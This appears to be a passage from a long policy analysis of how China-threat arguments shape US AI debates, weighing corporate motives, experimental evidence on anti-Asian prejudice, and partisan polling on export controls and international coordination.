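Because these companies stand to profit from fear of China, their warnings are very weak evidence that the threat is real. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that China is about to overtake the United States in military AI. A contractor that sells military AI would probably say so either way, perhaps with a 95% chance if it is true and a 90% chance if it is false. Hearing the contractor say so should therefore raise your estimate only to about 51%. Stronger evidence would have to come from someone who isn't selling anything.

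The companies' own disagreements make the same point, because each takes the position that suits its business.

| Company | What it says about China | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | State AI laws would let China surge ahead | Fewer rules |
| Palantir and Scale AI | The Pentagon must adopt AI faster | Military contracts |
| OpenAI | America must build faster to prevail | Data centers, government customers, looser copyright |
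| Anthropic | Keep advanced chips from China | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Export controls are misguided | Chip sales |

Anthropic thinks that chip controls protect America's lead, and Nvidia thinks that they damage it. They can't both be right, but each company profits from its own position, so we can't tell which one is wrong by pointing out who benefits. The disagreement also shows that the industry doesn't have one China argument. A critic who says that the China threat serves technology companies has to explain why Nvidia, which sells the chips, lobbies against denying them to China.

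China's own behavior is a better test, and it gives critics a strong case against the claim that China is racing the United States to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction, since a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He writes that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Transformer notes that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress", including efficiency, adoption and building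 AI into physical products.

There is some evidence that China is racing to build advanced AI. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said that they want to build AGI, and in 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They fear that an American push to build it first could provoke China into a race.

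But China could be dangerous without racing to build AGI. The summer essay in Common Dreams argues that the two countries have different goals, and observes that China can develop its own language models almost as quickly as American companies can without making AGI its main goal. This is meant to be reassuring, but it's worrying to someone concerned about cyberattacks or surveillance, because a model's capabilities don't depend on why its developers built it. The critics have done much more to refute the claim that China is racing toward superintelligence than the claim that a powerful Chinese AI would be a threat.

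Two recent accusations about data centers show why each claim has to be checked separately. Kevin O'Leary, the television investor, said China was funding the opposition to data centers. Common Dreams replied that he had no evidence and that Fox News had to retract its coverage of the claim. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that actors in China had used its models for apparent influence operations in American debates about AI. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, took this as proof that Beijing had "put its thumb on" the discussion. OpenAI builds data centers, so it benefits from the suggestion that their opponents are serving China's interests. But it can also see how people use its models, so its report deserves more weight than O'Leary's remark. Even so, a Chinese attempt to exploit local anger doesn't show that China caused it, or that people angry about their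 electricity bills are wrong.

### Advocates who want binding rules

AI safety advocates who cite the China threat can answer that Whittaker objected to an argument that made regulation look unpatriotic, while they are asking for regulation. Amodei, for example, wants the government to be able to block his own company's models. Whatever his motives, that position is hard to reconcile with using China to avoid regulation.

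The defense answers the charge of avoiding regulation, but it doesn't answer other parts of the critique. First, a senator who has learned to fear a Chinese lead may, like Trump, treat that fear as a reason to reject safety rules. The lobbyists who make that case have more money than safety advocates and a simpler request. Hyams (2026) avoids that risk in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*. Hyams, who sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI rules, wants the United States and China to treat safety as a shared priority. Advocates can evidently ask for binding rules without invoking the China threat.

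Khlaaf's objection about the military also stands. A law that requires companies to test models before public release might not cover a weapon that is never released. Advocates could ask for the same scrutiny of military systems, but a plan that relies on AI for military superiority over China makes this harder, because the Pentagon will say that scrutiny causes delays.

The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that limits on AI models would need China's agreement, and that it's hard to imagine "a more incoherent policy stance" than seeking that agreement while denying China chips and accusing it of theft. "Incoherent" is too strong, because the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed arms control treaties with it. But hostility makes cooperation harder. Samm Sacks of New America was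 at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

The Internet Governance Project warns that once Washington treats AI as a matter of national security, it may decide to review and license American models too. This observation helps safety advocates. AI Now's history is mostly about companies that used the security argument to escape control. But governments tend to control things they consider vital to security, so a company that calls its product a weapon may eventually face government control itself.

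Critics also dispute that safety advocates are disinterested. Open Philanthropy, which funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Tarun Chhabra went from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology to the White House and later to Anthropic, which supports the chip controls he helped design. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival was at stake, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

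Trump's advisers have similar ties to a different set of companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, came from Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has advised Palantir's chief executive. Each administration heard about China from advisers who already shared a view of it, and the policy changed when the advisers changed.

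If the same few institutions train the experts, fund the research and staff the government, officials may mistake the group's shared assumptions for a consensus among independent experts, even if everyone involved is sincere. That is a good reason to seek outside opinions, particularly on how soon AGI will arrive and whether China is trying to build it. This overlap is weaker evidence that funding determines the conclusions. Transformer's critical history of the race, for example, also faulted Transformer's main funder.

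## The case that China-threat talk harms Asian Americans

A China-threat argument can hurt people even if it is sincere, accurate and free of corporate money. The worry is that Americans who learn to fear China become more hostile to anyone who looks Chinese, whatever the speaker intended. In *Can America Compete With China and Avoid Fueling Anti-Asian Hate*, Jeung (2021) wrote that Beijing had become Washington's main geopolitical target and that Asian Americans were "getting caught in the crossfire". Jeung co-founded Stop AAPI Hate, which collects reports of racist incidents against Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders (AAPI).

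People who make this argument don't usually deny that the Chinese government does harm. In June 2026, John C. Yang of the civil rights group Advancing Justice | AAJC called the Communist Party's economic espionage "a serious and legitimate challenge" in testimony to the House committee set up to deal with it (Yang 2026). People's Action's *How China Threat Narratives Feed Anti-Asian Racism and How to Fight Back* (2021) also grants that there are good reasons to criticize Beijing, but objects to politicians who inflate the danger. So an advocate can't answer these critics just by showing that the threat is real.

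The argument holds only if some listeners extend their fear of the Chinese state to people of Chinese or Asian descent, and those people suffer harassment, lost jobs or unfair prosecution as a result. China-threat talk about AI must also have this effect, not just talk about viruses or spies.

### The "Yellow Techno-Peril"

Kerry McInerney applied the argument to AI in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (*Big Data & Society*, 2024). As a research fellow at the AI Now Institute, McInerney collected news articles in 2022 and 2023 through daily Google alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race". McInerney then analyzed the language of the relevant articles, which were mostly American, along with statements by officials, generals and executives.

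The title joins two older ideas. "Yellow Peril" is the fear that people from Asia will invade or dominate the West, and it goes back to the 19th century and earlier. It treats a country's government, economy and people, including emigrants, as a single danger. "Techno-Orientalism", a term from 1995, means Western unease about Asian technology. It first described the American panic over Japan in the 1980s, when Japan seemed likely to dominate the future. McInerney argues that talk of an AI race has moved this unease from Japan to China and combined it with the older fear.

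The standard cautionary example also comes from the 1980s. In 1982, two men from Detroit's auto industry beat to death Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman whom they blamed for the loss of jobs to Japanese carmakers.

Some of McInerney's examples are striking. One journalist traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and wrote that Chinese citizens accept controls on their liberties "with a docility that surprises Western observers". In 2023, an American general explained why his country's military AI would be more ethical than its rivals' by saying that Americans live in a "Judeo-Christian society" and have a moral compass, and that "not everybody does". Both men moved from a government's actions to the character of its people. Other examples are weaker. McInerney thinks a call to awaken America's "animal spirits" echoes scientific racism, but economists have used that phrase for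 business confidence since Keynes.

McInerney chose these texts for their relevance, so we can't use them to estimate how common such language is. The paper also didn't test readers. It shows that racial stereotypes appear in the debate about AI, but we need other evidence to know whether they change how anyone treats Asian Americans.

McInerney's recommendations are milder than the paper's title. McInerney wants people to criticize Beijing for its treatment of the Uyghurs, but to attribute such policies to political and economic incentives and racial ideology rather than to Chinese culture. McInerney also wants commentators to consider whether "arms race" is the right term, avoid describing the two countries as irreconcilable civilizations, and stop treating Chinese people as extensions of the Chinese state. An AI safety advocate could follow all this advice and still support export controls.

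### Does fear of China spread to Asian Americans?

Surveys alone can't show whether fear of China causes anti-Asian prejudice, because the causation might run the other way. D. G. Kim's dissertation, *Anti-Asian Racism and the Racial Politics of U.S.-China Great Power Rivalry*, found that racialized views of Asians predict support for hawkish policies toward China, sometimes better than party or ideology. Randomized experiments can distinguish between the two possibilities.

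Robert Ralston ran an experiment with 1,220 Americans for *American decline and anti-Asian American sentiment*. Some read that the United States was declining relative to China economically, militarily or in prestige, and a control group did not. People who read about China's military rise scored 4% higher on a scale of resentment toward Asian Americans. Ralston calls the effects modest. The same messages did not raise resentment toward African Americans, which suggests that they did not simply put people in a bad mood.

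*Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* combined an experiment with a study of CNN and Fox News transcripts from 2010 to 2020. Both networks increasingly portrayed China as a threat. In the experiment, people who saw such portrayals became more hawkish on foreign policy and more resentful of Asian Americans, even when the country under threat wasn't the United States. The effects were strongest among Republicans, the group AI safety advocates most hope to reach by talking about China.

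Other experiments, described in The Diplomat (2025), measured something closer to behavior. About 2,000 Americans read short news items and then rated 18 invented applicants for an entry-level job. The last item was about China, and its topic varied at random, from espionage to economic rivalry with the United States. The researchers found bias against Chinese American applicants, though they describe the impact as "limited in size and scope". Francis-Tan, in *How does the perception of China impact Americans' attitudes towards Asian Americans*, reports that the results of three experiments with this kind of design fit "statistical discrimination" better than racial prejudice. In statistical discrimination, people mark an applicant down because of what they believe about the group, such as a higher risk of spying, rather than because they dislike its members. Both harm the applicant, but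 a belief about risk may be easier to correct than a dislike, and it also depends more on what politicians say about China.

*COVID-19, Perceived Foreign Interference, and Anti-Chinese Sentiment* (Tan and Tao, 2024) may be the most useful study for AI safety advocates because it compared two accusations against the same government. It surveyed 597 Americans and 544 Australians in 2021 and again in 2022.

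- **The cover-up.** In 2021 a random half read that the Chinese government had hidden the coronavirus for months. This made no significant difference to how warmly people felt toward Chinese visitors or toward citizens and permanent residents of Chinese heritage. Americans who read the accusation rated the latter at 72 degrees out of 100, against 70 for those who didn't.
- **The hidden influence.** In 2022 a random half read that the Chinese government had tried to extend its influence through its ties to the local Chinese community. Trust in Chinese Americans fell from 3.52 to 3.38 on a five-point scale. Trust in Chinese Australians fell further, from 3.37 to 3.13.

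The American result is shaky, because a gap that large would turn up about 8% of the time even if the statement had no effect, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. But the pattern makes sense, since a story about a government working through its emigrants gives people a reason to suspect a neighbor, which a story about a government's misconduct need not do.

The drop in American trust is small, at about 0.15 standard deviations, but climate messages usually move opinion by less than 0.1. The measures are too different for a precise comparison, but an advocate can't assume that a China argument would do much more to win support than to spread suspicion.

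These experiments mostly measured attitudes soon after people read a single message. The effects may fade within days, or they may build up, since Americans who follow the news hear about the Chinese threat every week.

### The "Chinese virus"

Much of the evidence people cite on this subject comes from 2020, when Trump and others called the coronavirus the "Chinese virus". PsyPost's *Implicit bias against Asians increased after Trump's secretary of state and others* (2021) describes research by Sean Darling-Hammond and colleagues, who found that unconscious bias against Asian Americans rose after such language spread. In *COVID-19 and Asian Americans*, Chan, Kim and Leung traced 1.4 million tweets and concluded that Trump's rhetoric had popularized racially charged names for the virus. They also found that the rhetoric pushed Asian Americans, many of whom had belonged to neither party, toward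 the Democrats. Dolan's *COVID-19 coverage linked to rise in anti-Asian sentiment, especially among Trump supporters* (2025) summarizes a later study that linked the fall in Americans' regard for Asians to the severity of the pandemic and the intensity of the news coverage.

That last finding shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of the disease. The two arrived together, and people may avoid a group they associate with infection whatever politicians call the virus. Lu, Kaushal and colleagues, in *Examining Attitudes toward Asians throughout the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that reminding people of the pandemic worsened their attitudes toward living or working with East Asians and also South Asians, even though India had nothing to do with the virus's origin. Tan and Tao's null result on the cover-up also counts against the idea that blaming China was enough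 by itself to worsen attitudes, and some other experiments that stressed the virus's Chinese origin found no effect on average. Perhaps everyone had already heard the message by then.

AI gives people no reason to fear infection from strangers, so the pandemic is poor evidence about AI. But 2020 does show that hostility connected with China can quickly fall on Asian Americans of every background. Jeung reported in 2021 that 45% of Asian American adults had experienced racism since the pandemic began.

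### The China Initiative

Espionage is a closer parallel, because the spies are supposedly after technology. In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative to prosecute people who stole secrets for China. That year FBI director Christopher Wray called China a "whole-of-society" threat, not just a threat from its government.

McInerney cites an MIT Technology Review investigation which found that 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that looks for people spying for China will probably find many with family or professional ties there. The investigation's more damaging finding is that the Initiative began with economic espionage but came to cover cases with any connection to China. Under a program that broad, a scientist can be prosecuted over a link to a Chinese university even if nobody stole anything.

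The Biden administration ended the Initiative in 2022. Bick (2026), reporting for Northwest Asian Weekly on a discussion between two historians, notes that House Republicans had introduced two bills to revive it as recently as 2024. Bick also writes that the Initiative helped spur anti-Asian violence in 2019 and 2020, but gives no evidence, and the pandemic is an obvious alternative explanation for much of the violence.

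The damage to research is easier to believe. Ian Shin, one of the historians, works with scholars at the University of Michigan's Center for Chinese Studies. He said that students there were changing what they planned to study and where they planned to live, and that they feared the government would revoke their visas if they left the country for a summer of research. Shin also described the case of Yunqing Jian, a Chinese student whom prosecutors charged over bringing a crop fungus into the United States. The prosecutors told the court that the fungus could cause "devastating harm", but it was already common in the country, and they admitted that they had found no ill intent. According to Bick, they still asked for a prison sentence four times the guidelines' maximum.

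All of this harm came through the government. Even if China-threat talk has only a small effect on the average voter, it could have a large effect on a few thousand scientists if it persuades officials to investigate them, and opinion surveys would not measure that effect.

### Attitudes in 2025 and 2026

The Asian American Foundation's *STAATUS Index 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,778 adults and found that about one in five were concerned that Chinese Americans pose a threat to American society. Of those, 85% gave national security as a reason, 72% gave the job market, and fewer mentioned culture or public health. The most common reason for concern about Chinese Americans is therefore also the subject of China-threat arguments.

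It's hard to tell whether this suspicion is growing. The Asian American Foundation's *STAATUS Index 2025* (2025) reported that a record 40% of Americans thought Asian Americans were more loyal to their country of origin than to the United States. A year later, Axios' *America's most anxious racial group* (2026) reported that nearly a quarter thought them more loyal to another country and half were unsure. With so many unsure, the lower figure probably doesn't mean suspicion fell.

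Many Asian Americans say they feel the effects. *Where are you really from* (2026), by the Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, found that 53% of US-born Asian Americans are regularly treated as outsiders, almost the same as the 56% of those born abroad. Among US-born Asian Americans who are often treated this way, 29% feel they belong in the country only a little or not at all, nearly three times the rate among those who aren't.

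Reports of outright hate have fallen since the pandemic years. AP-NORC's *AAPI adults are skeptical of tariffs and have more unfavorable views*, a June 2025 poll, found that one in four AAPI adults said they had experienced a hate crime or incident in the past year, fewer than in October 2023. That includes 13% who had faced slurs or verbal harassment and 7% who had received threats of violence. In the 2026 STAATUS survey, 22% of AAPI adults said someone had insulted them because of their race in the past year, compared with 15% of white adults, 28% of Hispanic adults and 40% of Black adults.

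These incidents became less common after 2023, when talk of an AI race with China was widespread, which is hard to reconcile with such talk being a major cause. But the pandemic was fading over the same period, which might have hidden a smaller increase caused by AI rhetoric. Americans' opinion of China itself also seems to have been at its worst in 2023, so the trends are at least compatible with a link between fear of China and hostility to Asian Americans.

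### Naming the Party instead of the people

The usual reply is that advocates can avoid this harm by choosing their words carefully. Advancing Justice | AAJC (2023) itself advises speakers to criticize the Chinese Communist Party's harmful policies, "not 'China' or 'the Chinese'".

There is a test of something close to this. In June 2025 the research organization NORC surveyed over 2,000 American adults for the Committee of 100 and showed them an invented news article about the theft of American intellectual property. For a random half the thief was "China", and for the others it was "the Chinese government". Collitt, Jao and Tsai (2026), in *Americans favor cooperation with China, despite Washington's tougher approach*, reported the results:

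| Answer | Article blamed "China" | Article blamed "the Chinese government" |
|---|---|---|
| Very favorable view of legal immigrants from China | 14% | 28% |
| People of Chinese descent are much more loyal to the US than to China | 11% | 21% |

This is a remarkable result for a change of a word or two, and it may be overstated. The published figures cover only the most positive answer to each question, so some of the change may come from people who already felt "somewhat" favorable. Apparently every participant read one of the two articles, so we can't tell whether "the Chinese government" does no harm or just less harm. The test also didn't include "Communist Party", which may have a different effect. Still, advocates lose nothing by making the change, and in a case of state espionage "the Chinese government" is also more accurate.

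Careful wording has limits. Tan and Tao's message about hidden influence blamed "the Chinese government" but still seems to have lowered trust, because it described that government as acting through the Chinese community. People's Action criticizes a 2020 speech by Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, even though he named the Party, as the advice recommends. He warned that Americans' grandchildren "may be at the mercy of the Chinese Communist Party".

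Some people also present hostility toward Chinese immigrants as criticism of the Communist Party. Peng (2026), in *Expressing (distorted) dissent against the Party-state out of internalised racism on X*, discusses a post that called on the US government to deport Chinese immigrants who seemed to be "pro-CCP". Because nobody can see another person's opinion of the Party, the demand would in practice put every Chinese immigrant under suspicion.

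### How far the evidence applies to AI

The experiments tested messages about military power, espionage, theft and disease, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. The closest matches are these:

| China-threat argument about AI | Closest message in an experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| America must build AI faster than China | China is rising while America declines | Slightly more resentment of Asian Americans |
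| China is stealing American models | China, or its government, steals intellectual property | Warmer views when the article blamed the government |
| AI companies must guard against Chinese spies | Beijing works through the Chinese community | Slightly less trust in Chinese Americans |
| America shouldn't sell advanced chips to China | None | Unknown |

The race version resembles Ralston's messages about decline, so it probably carries a small risk. The denial version, which AI safety advocates tend to prefer, is harder to judge because it combines two kinds of policy. A campaign to keep Chinese spies out of AI companies gives people an obvious reason to distrust a Chinese American colleague, but a ban on chip sales doesn't, because it is about goods and the companies that buy them.

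Leopold Aschenbrenner's call to "lock down" the AI companies belongs to the second kind, and so do some plans to protect model weights. An AI company trying to keep out spies could be tempted to screen people by where they or their parents were born, much as the China Initiative ended up treating any tie to China as suspicious. Nearly a quarter of Americans already support a broad ban on Chinese students and researchers, according to Collitt and colleagues. Madeline Hsu, the other historian in the discussion Bick covered, called sorting possible spies by race or national origin "a crude instrument" that would not improve security.

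Advocates don't need that instrument to protect model weights. A company can limit how many employees have access to the weights, record every attempt to copy them and apply the same rules to everyone, which would also stop a thief who isn't Chinese.

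## How far Republicans and Democrats differ over China and AI

Republicans are much more hostile to China than Democrats are, and the assumption that China-threat arguments win conservatives and lose progressives starts from that fact. But the gap between the parties varies across questions about AI. Majorities of both parties would keep advanced technology from China. The parties disagree more about whether winning an AI race matters, and most about working with Beijing.

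### Hostility to China

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan pollster, regularly asks Americans whether China is a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States. In January 2026, 44% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats chose "enemy", according to *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026). Pew's party figures include independents who say they lean toward that party.

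| Share calling China an enemy | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | 53% | 20% | 33 points |
| Spring 2023 | 53% | 27% | 26 points |
| Spring 2024 | 59% | 28% | 31 points |
| Spring 2025 | 45% | 22% | 23 points |
| January 2026 | 44% | 14% | 30 points |

Both parties have become less hostile toward China since 2024. Hostility fell 14 points among Republicans in the year Trump returned to office and then held steady. Among Democrats, it fell six points that year and eight more by the following January. The gap between the parties is about as wide as it was in 2024.

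The difference between the parties is easy to exaggerate. More than half of Republicans don't call China an enemy. Most Democrats (72%) call it a competitor, and only 34% of Democrats had a favorable opinion of it in March 2026, compared with 18% of Republicans.

Republicans also differ sharply by age:

| | Enemy | Competitor | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans under 50 | 32% | 57% | 10% |
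| Republicans 50 and over | 55% | 41% | 2% |
| Democrats under 50 | 10% | 73% | 15% |
| Democrats 50 and over | 18% | 71% | 9% |

On this question, Republicans under 50 are closer to older Democrats (14 points apart) than to older Republicans (23 points apart). An advocate who calls China the enemy uses a word that most older Republicans would choose but most younger ones wouldn't.

Republicans are also split between supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, who make up about 70% of Republicans, and the rest of the party. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) reports that 73% of MAGA Republicans saw China's rise as a critical threat in 2025, compared with 55% of other Republicans and 44% of Democrats. On this question, non-MAGA Republicans were closer to Democrats than to MAGA Republicans.

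The parties are furthest apart on what relationship the US should have with China. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports that in July 2025, 66% of Democrats and a third of Republicans preferred friendly cooperation and engagement with China to actively trying to limit its power. That was the widest gap since the Council first asked in 2006. A year earlier, only 47% of Democrats had preferred cooperation. The Council also asks people to rate their feelings toward China from 0 to 100. The Star's *Rise in Republicans wary of China as bipartisan agreement lessens* (2026) reports that the parties' ratings were 16 points apart, the most in half a century.

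The Council suggests several reasons for the change among Democrats. They may dislike Trump's way of competing with China more than competition itself. Tariffs raised prices, which made trade with China look better. Democrats also worry more about corruption and threats to democracy at home than about anything abroad. None of this is proven, but the first reason fits Pew's finding that only 11% of Democrats trust Trump to make good decisions about China, compared with 71% of Republicans. If that reason is right, Democrats' answers about China partly reflect their views of Trump and could change again under another president.

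### Who is ahead in AI, and who cares

The gap is smaller when pollsters ask about AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in a June survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Only 29% of Democrats said it was unimportant, about twice the share of Republicans. Opinion differed more by age than by party, with 56% of people 65 and over saying U.S. leadership was highly important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

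The same survey asked which country is more advanced in AI.

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| China is more advanced | 30% | 43% |
| The US is more advanced | 17% | 9% |
| About equal | 20% | 16% |
| Not sure | 33% | 32% |

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead of the United States, but less likely to be concerned about it. Telling Democrats that China is catching up would therefore add little, since many already believe it is ahead. An advocate would have to show them why that matters.

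These answers also make it harder to argue that a lead over China gives American companies time for safety work, because only 12% of Americans think their country is ahead. A Republican who believes China is winning would see no lead to use for safety work, and might conclude that American companies should hurry. Advocates would first have to convince most listeners that the United States is ahead, which is odd to say while warning them about China.

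The gap is wider when a survey asks directly about a race. American Compass' *Disfavored Nation* (2026) reports an early May YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters, in which 49% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats said that winning the AI race with China was very important. More Democrats, 35%, rejected the premise by choosing the answer "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress". About one in five Republicans chose it too. The answer is optimistic, so many Democrats evidently don't object to AI itself. It isn't obviously progressive either, because critics who say the race serves big technology companies don't usually believe that everyone benefits.

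*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarizes an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from late September, about two weeks after Amodei and Trump argued in public over a slowdown. According to Fortune, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with countries like China, the lowest share for any of the six goals. Republicans and Democrats differed over competition, but similar shares of each wanted human control to be a priority.

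The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group for AI regulation, found similar agreement among likely voters in June. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 82% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats agreed with a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should address it. Both figures are probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them and this one presented the risk as fact. But that bias would affect both parties, and it doesn't explain why their figures are so close.

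Most Republicans already say they care about human control of AI, so advocates may have little need to bring up China to make them care. Survey questions about one goal at a time can't show whether Republicans would still want strict rules if those rules might make America lose its lead.

### Keeping technology from China

Majorities in both parties already support the denial version of the China-threat argument. In AIPI's June poll, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware, and 71% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats supported requiring AI companies to protect their systems against foreign governments.

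Other pollsters found larger gaps:

| Policy | Poll | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban sales of sensitive high-tech products to China | Chicago Council on Global Affairs, spring 2026 | 87% | 61% | 26 points |
| Ban all sales of AI chips to China | American Compass, May 2026 | 67% | 50% | 17 points |
| Restrict sharing of AI with China, Russia and other adversaries | AIPI, June 2026 | 72% | 61% | 11 points |
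| Require AI companies to guard against foreign governments | AIPI, June 2026 | 71% | 65% | 6 points |

Republicans and Democrats are nearly as far apart on the Chicago Council's question about the ban as they are on whether China is an enemy, so the parties don't quite converge on policy. But most Democrats support the ban, while most don't call China an enemy.

Some of the variation probably comes from wording. The Council asked about high technology in general. AIPI asked about AI, named Russia along with China, and let people say they weren't sure. Before asking, it also gave them one argument against controls and one for them, which claimed that controls would stop adversaries from "using American technology against us". Its results therefore don't quite measure people's initial opinions.

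Part of the disagreement over selling chips to China is about how strict a ban should be. American Compass asked first whether to sell them at all, and then whether to sell only older ones. Half of Democrats would ban every sale, and another 38% would sell only chips a year or two behind the best. The remaining 12% would sell the most advanced chips, compared with about 4% of Republicans. Few people in either party would oppose a campaign to keep the newest chips from China, but a total ban would divide Democrats in half.

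The survey then asked people who opposed at least some sales which argument they found most convincing. Among those who wanted a total ban, 44% chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian government, and 17% chose the argument that America is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead. American Compass did not report these answers by party, but they suggest that the race is not the main reason most of these voters want a ban.

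AIPI and American Compass both have a stake in their poll results. American Compass, a conservative think tank, wants Congress to ban sales of advanced AI chips to China and has released a plan for doing so. Sponsors can influence a poll through the questions they choose and the results they publish. But the Chicago Council, which is not campaigning for a chip ban, found at least as much support for restrictions.

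The party gap on technology sales is also new. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 78% of Democrats and about 83% of Republicans told the Council that they supported a ban on selling sensitive technology to China. A year later Republican support hadn't changed, but Democratic support had fallen to 56%. Perhaps some Democrats had come to associate any measure against China with Trump's tariffs, since the technology was no less dangerous in 2025 and a Democratic administration had introduced the chip controls.

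If that is the explanation, it counts against the view that Democrats object to denying China chips on principle. The explanation may also be out of date, because Trump has since allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip and Democrats in Congress have attacked him for it. Democratic support for the ban had risen five points to 61% by spring 2026, but a change that small could be chance.

### How much of an 11-point gap could be chance

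Poll results for each party are less precise than those for the full sample because they are based on fewer people. AIPI's June poll had 1,007 respondents, of whom about 35% were Democrats and 34% Republicans, or roughly 350 people in each party.

To see how uncertain the 11-point gap on export controls is, take each party's share of supporters, multiply it by the share who aren't supporters, and divide by the number of people. Then add the two results, take the square root, and multiply by 1.96, which gives the usual 95% margin:

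1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 350 + 0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 350) ≈ 0.07

The margin is about 7 points, so the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 18.

That calculation treats the respondents as a simple random sample, but AIPI recruited them through web panels and then weighted the answers, counting some people more than others to match the electorate. Weighting makes the results less precise. A simple random sample of 1,007 would have a margin of error of about 3.1 points for a single percentage, while AIPI reports 4.2, about a third larger. If the party figures lose precision at the same rate, the uncertainty in the gap grows from 7 points to between 9 and 10. The real gap could then be as small as 1 or 2 points or as large as 20. The real difference on guarding AI systems, where the measured gap is 6 points, could easily be zero.

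A second, separate poll found almost the same gap. AIPI's *Generic Toplines* (2026) reports a January survey of 2,830 respondents in which Republicans were 10 points more supportive of export controls than Democrats. This makes it much more likely that Republicans really are somewhat more supportive.

But the same comparison raises a different problem:

| AIPI question | Republicans, January to June | Democrats, January to June |
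|---|---|---|
| Support export controls | 55% to 72% | 45% to 61% |
| Support security rules for AI companies | 69% to 71% | 68% to 65% |
| Put keeping AI from enemies ahead of developers' freedom | 78% to 74% | 62% to 77% |

Between January and June, support for export controls rose by 16 or 17 points in each party, about twice what chance would explain even after allowing for weighting. Over the same period, the share of Democrats worried about America's enemies getting AI went from 16 points below the Republican share to 3 points above it. Someone who saw only one of the polls could have concluded that the parties differed greatly on this question or not at all, depending on the poll.

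Opinion may really have changed. In the first half of 2026, AI companies released models that were much better at hacking, and the news about them may have worried people. The order of the questions could also matter. In January, export controls were the first AI policy on AIPI's list. In June, they came after ten other questions about AI, several of which mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons or loss of control. Thinking about those dangers first may make people more willing to support restrictions. However, the question on security rules came right after the one on export controls both times, and its results hardly changed. Question order therefore can't fully explain the shift on export controls, unless support for security rules was already about as high as it could go.

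The safest reading is that most Republicans support export controls, most Democrats probably do too, and Republican support is somewhat higher. The exact percentages are much less certain, particularly the January finding that only 45% of Democrats supported the controls.

### Working with other countries

Amodei and several others who warn about China also want to coordinate with it on safety. Republicans and Democrats disagree more about this coordination than about denying China technology.

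*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from May in which six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulations with other countries, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. The full question, which Fox News (2026) published, doesn't mention China. A respondent could favor coordination with Britain or Japan in mind, or oppose it because of the European Union's rules, without having any view about China.

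AIPI's June poll suggests that Republican resistance is fairly soft. It asked about shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, compared them to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and mentioned coordination with allies. It also included the objection that China might keep developing AI without restrictions. Republicans supported the standards by 49% to 33%, and Democrats by 55% to 28%. This doesn't contradict the Fox poll, because Fox pushed everyone to choose a side and AIPI didn't. But Republicans seem much more open to a specific agreement with a familiar precedent than to coordination in general.

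Republicans are much less open than Democrats to working with China. In the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, 66% of Democrats but only 23% of Republicans said it was very important to work with China on issues of common concern. That 43-point gap is larger than any of the gaps on technology sales. A safety plan that combines export controls with an agreement with China would therefore divide the parties mainly over the agreement, which would require Republicans to accept a kind of diplomacy that most of them don't consider a priority.

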